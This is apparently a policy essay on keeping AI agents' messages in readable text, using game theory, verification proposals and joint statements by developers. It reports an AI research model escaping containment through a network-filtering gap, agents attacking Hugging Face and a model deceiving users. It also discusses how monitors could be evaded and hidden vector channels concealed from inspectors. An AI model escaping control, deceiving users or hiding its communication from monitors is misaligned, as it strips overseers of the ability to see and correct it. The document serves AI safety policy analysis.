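The 10 percent row is probably closest to copies working inside one company, whose messages outsiders never see. Internal research agents have no customers to lose, but L would include the value of any lead over competitors that the company gave up. If all competitors took on the same tax, L would mostly disappear, so companies might jointly accept a tax that none would accept alone.

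The rule treats the tax and the loss as if they fell in the same year. In this example, a developer that switched and escaped detection for three years would save $4.5 billion, so the switch would be profitable even after a one-time loss of $3 billion. The rule also leaves out harm to the public, which a developer may care about but doesn't have to pay for. Executives can't know B very accurately, because much of it is the cost of incidents that haven't happened. OpenAI would probably have estimated a higher B after its agents attacked Hugging Face than before.

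### What have developers already paid?

After that attack, OpenAI accepted delays that at least one major competitor did not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the attack and to early evidence about Astra's skill at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down.

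Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new system for monitoring Astra's use of tools in training and tests also adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. The 20% is OpenAI's estimate, and the company said the overhead differs considerably between tasks.

That money pays for reading the text, and the legibility tax would be extra. If readable text took 20 percent more computing to produce, and monitoring added 20 percent to the total, the developer would pay 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as much as for unmonitored opaque work. Still, a company that spends this much on a monitor presumably sees some value in having text for it to read. One reason, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, is that extra computing improves a monitor faster when it can see the model's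 reasoning.

OpenAI may come to depend less on its agents' text. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes, which read a model's internal numbers. The other layers are a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response. Probes could make monitoring cheaper if they reduced how much text the reviewing model had to read. But better probes would also reduce what OpenAI would lose by letting its agents stop writing text.

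OpenAI has accepted delays as well. A two-week pause uses up about a quarter of a two-month lead, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the slowdown would affect later releases more than the next model. The company paused training again after a research model escaped from a restricted environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the model had found a gap in the filtering of its network traffic. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In November, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

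These decisions show that a leading developer will give up weeks of progress after a serious incident, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would accept a permanent tax. A pause is temporary, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It shelved GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, and a model that deceives users might have been hard to sell anyway. Yicai also quotes sceptics who wondered whether companies would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

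Astra's release is evidence that competitors would not tolerate a permanent legibility tax. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the document that reported the decline in monitorability also put Astra in OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and had built working attacks on them. OpenAI therefore released a model that was harder to monitor just as monitoring became more important. It was willing to pay for a system to read Astra's reasoning, but apparently unwilling to do what was needed to keep that reasoning as informative as Sol's.

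The only permanent legibility taxes on record are DeepSeek's language reward, a very small one, and perhaps OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI adopted the monitoring while in a weak commercial position. Its revenue grew 18 percent between the first and second quarters, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue passed $11.5 billion. That position makes OpenAI's willingness to accept the tax more impressive, but also gives it a strong reason to reduce the tax once the memory of the Hugging Face attack fades.

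## Could competitors agree to keep messages legible, and could anyone check?

Competing developers could probably keep an agreement to use legible messages if using text put them at little disadvantage and they could detect cheating within a few months. At present, nobody outside a company can reliably tell whether its agents exchange vectors, and none of the main joint statements by developers or governments covers messages between agents. An agreement would also have to deal with developers that didn't join, and with messages becoming less legible too gradually to violate a simple rule.

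### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether their agents will exchange text or vectors. The table shows invented payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps text | B switches to vectors |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps text** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A switches to vectors** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps text, A gets 4 by switching and 3 by keeping text. If B switches, A gets 2 by switching and 1 by keeping text. Switching is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both switch and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept text.

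The payoff of 4 for switching while the other developer keeps text assumes that a developer loses little when it can no longer read its own agents' messages. If it would miss faults or suffer more incidents like the Hugging Face attack, the payoff might be only 2.5. Neither developer would then gain by switching first, so mutual restraint would be stable even without a penalty for switching.

But both developers could still end up with vectors, because A prefers 2 to 1 if B has switched. A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A believes B will keep text with probability p, keeping text is worth 3p + (1 − p) to A, and switching is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Keeping text is at least as good when

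p ≥ 2/3.

Even a false rumor would therefore lead A to switch if it lowered A's confidence in B from 90 to 60 percent. With these payoffs, developers need reassurance more than punishment. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* makes a similar argument for shared disclosure of how readable each model's reasoning is. Most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make the sacrifices it requires without knowing that competitors are making them too.

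It is unclear whether 4 or 2.5 is more realistic. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers, because the same amount of misalignment does more harm in a more capable model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes Carroll, adds that customers may avoid a system its developer can't monitor. But it predicts that developers will sacrifice too much monitorability by default, since much of the benefit goes to the public. 4 seems more realistic for copies of a model doing research inside one company, where speed is worth most and there are no customers to lose.

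### Why detection has to be fast

Even if switching alone pays 4, developers may hold back because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps text until the other switches, and then exchanges vectors forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a developer values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Keeping text forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Switching brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping text is at least as good when

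3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

A patient company would easily meet that condition. But it assumes that B notices the switch after one round. If B takes k rounds to notice, A collects 4 in each of them, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ) + 2δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

For k = 4, δ must be at least 0.84. If a round is three months, a company that expected to hide its switch for a year would need to value next quarter's payoff at least 84 percent as much as this quarter's. A company in a close race may not value it that highly. If it sees a 20 percent chance each quarter that the race will be decided before the next one, its δ is at most 0.8. At 0.8, it would keep text if its rival could catch a switch within nine months, but not if detection took a year.

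A larger penalty can make up for slow detection. Retaliation lowers A's payoff from 3 to 2, a loss of 1 per round. Adding a fine of 2 per round would triple that loss and lower the required δ from 0.84 to 0.71. Cutting the detection time from four rounds to two, without the fine, would also lower it to 0.71. Faster detection therefore matters as much as larger penalties, and it may be easier to achieve, since the EU's fines are capped and large developers can afford them.

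If retaliation is permanent, one mistake ends the agreement. With a 5 percent chance of a false accusation each quarter, the agreement would last five years on average. A developer that retaliates also gives up the oversight that the agreement was meant to protect. Developers would do better to have accusations investigated before acting on them.

Detection can be slow now. The public learned of Astra's reported looped design only through a leak, two days before the release. If a company changed how its internal agents communicate, there might be no release to prompt a leak.

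### Three ways to coordinate

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes the same coordination problem in policy terms. The paper, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in September 2025, covers models that stop reasoning in human language but doesn't analyze messages between agents.

The paper considers three ways to coordinate, and the choice depends on how large the legibility tax is compared with the benefit to society:

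- **Voluntary agreement:** If the tax is small, companies could simply all commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable.
- **Domestic policy:** If the tax is large enough to tempt companies to break their word, a government could require monitorable reasoning from every sufficiently advanced model. It could also refuse to buy models that fell short.
- **International agreement:** If the tax is so large that governments fear losing research to other countries, they may need to adopt the rule together. This would be difficult, but possible if the United States and China both came to see monitoring as important to their own safety.

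Nobody knows how much efficiency AI developers would give up by keeping reasoning in text. In an informal survey, people working on technical AI safety estimated how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI matches human abilities. The median answer was ten times, with enormous disagreement. The person who ran the survey doubted that coordination could survive if neuralese was more than about three times as efficient as text.

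Those figures amount to a legibility tax of 900 and 200 percent more computing. For agents that spend most of their time using tools, the rough estimate for messages alone was under 10 percent. By the paper's logic, a voluntary agreement might therefore work for messages even if reasoning needed a treaty. However, the tax on messages could rise sharply once agents reasoned in vectors, so an agreement about messages may not last long without one about reasoning.

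Delaney and colleagues also sketch measures for verifying compliance with all three kinds of coordination. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, and that governments set up verification infrastructure before they need it. They also recommend that outside researchers look for ways to monitor and control new architectures, in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. Developers have started on the tests, as OpenAI's figures for Astra show. The infrastructure is more urgent for an agreement, because until someone can check compliance, each developer has to guess whether the others are complying.

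An agreement that lasted only a few years could do harm. The same author worried that if it collapsed, developers would suddenly apply huge amounts of computing power to designs they had avoided, and AI could become much more capable very quickly. This is a serious objection to a ban on opaque reasoning, but a weaker one to a rule about messages, because the measured gains from exchanging vectors have been small. However, nobody has measured those gains for thousands of agents doing research together.

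### What could an outsider check?

A rival that buys access to a company's model learns little about how that company's agents communicate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which checks on running models are feasible, compares how much of a model's reasoning Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show to customers. Anthropic can return the full reasoning, a summary or only a signature. OpenAI returns summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console, but software that connects to the model gets only a signed code. These disclosures cover a single model's reasoning and don't show what copies of a model send each other inside a data center.

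An inspector watching the data center's network would see many vectors even if all the agents wrote in English. A large model runs on many chips, which constantly pass hidden states to each other. Some operators also move caches between machines so that some chips can process prompts while others generate answers. To pick out a vector message between two agents, the inspector would need to know which chips were running which agent and what each transfer was for.

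Replaying messages would be a better test. The company would log everything its agents wrote to each other, and the inspector would choose messages from the log at random. The inspector would give a fresh copy of the receiving agent only the logged text, then check whether it produced the same output as before. If the planner in the calendar example had also sent its cache, the coder's output would probably differ. If one message in 1,000 came with vectors and a replay always exposed them, the inspector would need to replay about 3,000 messages for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

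In practice, the replay would need the same weights, software and random numbers, and even small differences between chips can change a token. The greater difficulty is that a company could leave some of its agents out of the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this problem for inference (running trained models), all of which inspectors must know about and monitor. One approach the paper describes as promising is to secure a data center so tightly that the model's weights can't leave, and then monitor the center closely.

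Inspectors would still have to find any data centers the company hadn't declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the measures it covers include visual and infrared satellite surveillance. Satellites may reveal a hidden data center, but they can't show whether the agents running there are writing in English.

Employees may be the best source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. A vector channel used by thousands of agents would take engineers to build and maintain. If 30 people knew about a secret channel, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody would do so is

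1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 percent.

If only five people knew, it would be 23 percent. This method could get weaker as AI agents take over more of the engineering. The paper suggests designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, which might help. An agent asked to connect two other agents by vectors would then decline, although a company determined to cheat could presumably train that refusal away.

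### What trade secrecy prevents

Developers won't let rivals read their agents' messages, for good reasons. A competitor can train its own model on another model's reasoning, which is one reason OpenAI has hidden its models' chains of thought since 2024. Messages between research agents would be even more revealing, because they would contain ideas the company hadn't yet used. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* points out that training details are also commercially sensitive and that outsiders often can't verify them. An inspector could therefore confirm that two agents exchanged only text but still not know whether they had learned in training to make that text look innocent.

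Companies could instead use an intermediary. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators a model's raw reasoning if that is proportionate to a specific purpose. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends using either an independent verification organization or evaluators who work inside developers. Under an agreement to keep messages legible, the evaluator would only need to tell competitors whether any agent receives another agent's internal numbers, and that answer would reveal very little about how the model works.

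In the longer term, an AI system that both companies trust might inspect the software and report only that answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this would be very useful but depends on favorable technical progress. Both companies would have to trust that the inspecting system had no hidden loyalties, which is the kind of thing monitoring is supposed to establish.

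According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice already requires each report to the AI Office to include five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If an evaluation involved several agents, the samples might contain messages between them. But five samples are far too few to detect an occasional vector message, and rivals wouldn't see the samples.

### Pachocki's warning and the replies

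A few hours after the report about Astra's design, Jakub Pachocki wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Such a race could start in the game where switching alone scores only 2.5, because developers that would prefer to keep their models' reasoning readable might stop doing so if they wrongly thought OpenAI already had.

Pachocki set out a fuller position four days later in the essay "An Alien Mind". OpenAI has mainly checked whether its models are aligned by reading reasoning that it doesn't directly train, and Pachocki writes that the company can rely on this less and less. Besides the changes that OpenAI measured in Astra, models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.

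This mixing matters for any norm about messages, because training agents to send harmless-looking messages could also make their private reasoning less honest.

Pachocki asks for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until shared bars exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Such bars would weaken the incentive to switch to neuralese, since a developer whose systems fell below them would have to stop scaling and lose the advantage it had gained by switching. But Pachocki doesn't specify in the essay how monitorable a model should be, or whether the bars should cover messages between agents.

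Rivals also had reasons to doubt that OpenAI would slow down. Pachocki himself offers people's need to defend against other AI systems as a reason to train smarter models quickly. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its research organization was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Sam Altman called the essay important, which is weaker than a promise to follow it.

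*Astra is hard to monitor* collects replies from individuals, mostly about reasoning inside one model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but was very worried about a slippery slope to many loops. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to organize an industrywide standard with careful technical specifications. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper and now at OpenAI, wanted frontier developers to commit never to train an unmonitorable model at frontier scale.

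Joshua Achiam argued that companies shouldn't coordinate around the chain of thought at all because it is too brittle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that companies shouldn't break a useful method early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Shavit has the better argument about what to do now. But Achiam's point is a good reason to base an agreement on what a monitor can detect, so that the agreement doesn't become worthless when written reasoning does.

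The policy writer Dean Ball instead concluded from the episode that the law should establish independent audits, as it does for companies' finances. People had argued about a technical question on social media with almost no reliable information. An auditor trusted by all sides could have told OpenAI's rivals within hours how much Astra's design had changed.

### Do any joint statements mention legibility?

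| Statement | Who supported it | Readable reasoning? | Messages between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, July 2025 | Researchers from rival developers, as individuals | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum brief, January 2026 | An industry body of large developers | Yes | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | About 1,337 employees of AI companies | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | No | No |

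The documents from Korbak et al. and the Frontier Model Forum show that staff at rival companies can agree on the value of readable reasoning, but neither document provides for inspections or penalties.

"Pacing the Frontier" has more senior support. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and chief scientists or cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Pachocki also signed it. The statement says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Those tools could include checks on how research agents communicate, but the statement doesn't mention such checks.

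The Paris Call is the broadest of these statements and the only one that governments signed. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the totals as six countries and ten companies. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories set no shared limits on risk.

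Several of its promises could still support a norm about messages. Signatories agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also see value in sharing timely information about AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". If they decided that a new vector channel between agents was such a signal, competitors might hear of it in weeks instead of a year, which would make restraint much easier to sustain in the repeated game. But Google's absence is a serious gap, because every company that signed would still face a leading competitor free to switch.

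### Open-weight models

An agreement among developers can't control how people use models whose weights anyone can download. LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and Interlat connect openly available models by vectors, and a business running its own copies could do the same without asking the developer. The developer could train the model to object or publish software that sends only text, but a user could remove either safeguard. The Paris Call acknowledges that people can strip safeguards from open-weight models and says that signatories should address this while preserving the benefits of open development, but it doesn't say how.

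This is less damaging to an agreement than it seems, because the agreement could leave most users alone. A business whose agents do ordinary tasks poses less danger than a frontier developer with thousands of agents doing AI research. The main risk is commercial. If businesses found that open models were much cheaper when they exchanged vectors, closed developers would face pressure to offer the same saving.

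Open weights also make one kind of cheating harder, because anyone can see how the model works. The developers of Nanbeige 4.2, a model from a Chinese laboratory, published its design, so researchers knew that it runs its layers twice, while outsiders are still guessing how many loops Astra uses. Sebastian Raschka calls Nanbeige 4.2 the first notable open-weight model to use looping, as far as he knows. Its developers found that more than two passes added barely any benefit and made training much slower, which suggests that competition may not push looping very far.

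### Chinese laboratories

Many proposals for norms are written with American companies in mind, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* says that its argument about coordination focuses on them. Whether Chinese developers must take part depends on how far behind they are and how much keeping text slows research. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and uses vectors while the American leaders keep text. If text slows the leaders' research by a tenth, they lose a tenth of a month each month, and their lead lasts five years. If it slows them by two thirds, the lead lasts nine months. American developers could therefore accept a small slowdown without China's agreement, but they would need that agreement to accept a large one.

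Chinese developers have their own reasons to keep using text. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse coding performance so that people could read its model's reasoning. A Chinese company that publishes its weights is also easier to check than a closed American one. Redwood Research, for example, has calculated the opaque serial depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without needing DeepSeek's permission.

None of this shows how a laboratory connects its agents internally. To learn that, each country would need some access to the other's data centers or staff. Interviews would be hardest to arrange where employees feared punishment for speaking to foreigners, and both governments might regard the agents' messages as state secrets. It would be easier to have each side's own evaluators report whether vector channels existed, but the other side would have little reason to believe them.

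### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors not to use a cheaper technology might be illegal. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety purpose doesn't automatically excuse them. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. An agreement not to send messages as vectors would differ because it would restrict one technique and leave companies free to compete on price. A company's lawyers might still advise against signing it.

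*Astra is hard to monitor* suggests explicit commitments that are "technically not an agreement for legal reasons". Each company would announce its own policy and hope that others followed. This would reduce the legal risk, but no company would have the right to inspect another or demand a penalty. A court might treat coordinated promises as an agreement anyway.

Joint disclosure probably carries less antitrust risk than a joint ban, because each company would remain free to choose its design. Companies would still do better to report to an independent evaluator than to exchange technical plans. A law requiring text would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with each other. Antitrust concerns may therefore make domestic policy necessary even if the tax is small enough for a voluntary agreement.

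### Drift by small steps

A developer could lose legibility gradually without clearly breaking an agreement. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that giving a model 30 percent more layers seems to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. The experiments had several confounding factors, and the author isn't very confident in the figure. If the figure is right, a developer could add 30 percent to the depth of each new model without breaking a rule against doubling it. After three releases, depth would have grown 2.2-fold and the length of those tasks eightfold.

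Comparing every model with the same old one would reveal that growth, but a limit set that way could still be too loose. By the same estimate, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would have a horizon about six times as long. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which Astra's horizon was about seven times as long as GPT-4's, and concludes that depth is a poor proxy for what a model can do silently. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, because the models differ in many other ways and looping probably helps less than adding new layers. The researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has consulted experts on circuits, says that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. A limit of hundreds of layers between tokens would restrict very little.

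Models' skill at evading monitors may grow more slowly than their skill at silent mathematics. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena. In this test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without being caught. Although the two estimates measure different abilities, they show why negotiators would struggle to agree on a number.

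An agreement about messages could use a much clearer line, which is whether any agent receives another agent's internal numbers. Developers might still approach that line in steps, first letting their agents share the cache of a manual, then of a project's files, and then of the agents' own notes about those files. Each change would save money and seem harmless, until the shared cache contained most of what the agents would otherwise have told each other. Messages written in text could also become less informative, as explanations shrank to a few words that only another copy of the model could interpret.

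An agreement could limit this drift by setting a fixed minimum for what a monitor must detect. Suppose a monitor that reads agents' messages now catches 95 percent of planted misbehavior, and a rule allows that rate to fall by 3 points with each new model. After five releases, the monitor would catch only 80 percent without anyone having broken the rule. With a fixed minimum of 90 percent, the second release would fail. OpenAI gave no figure for the limit it promised at Astra's launch, so competitors can't tell how much further it is willing to go, or when they could fairly accuse it of exceeding that limit.
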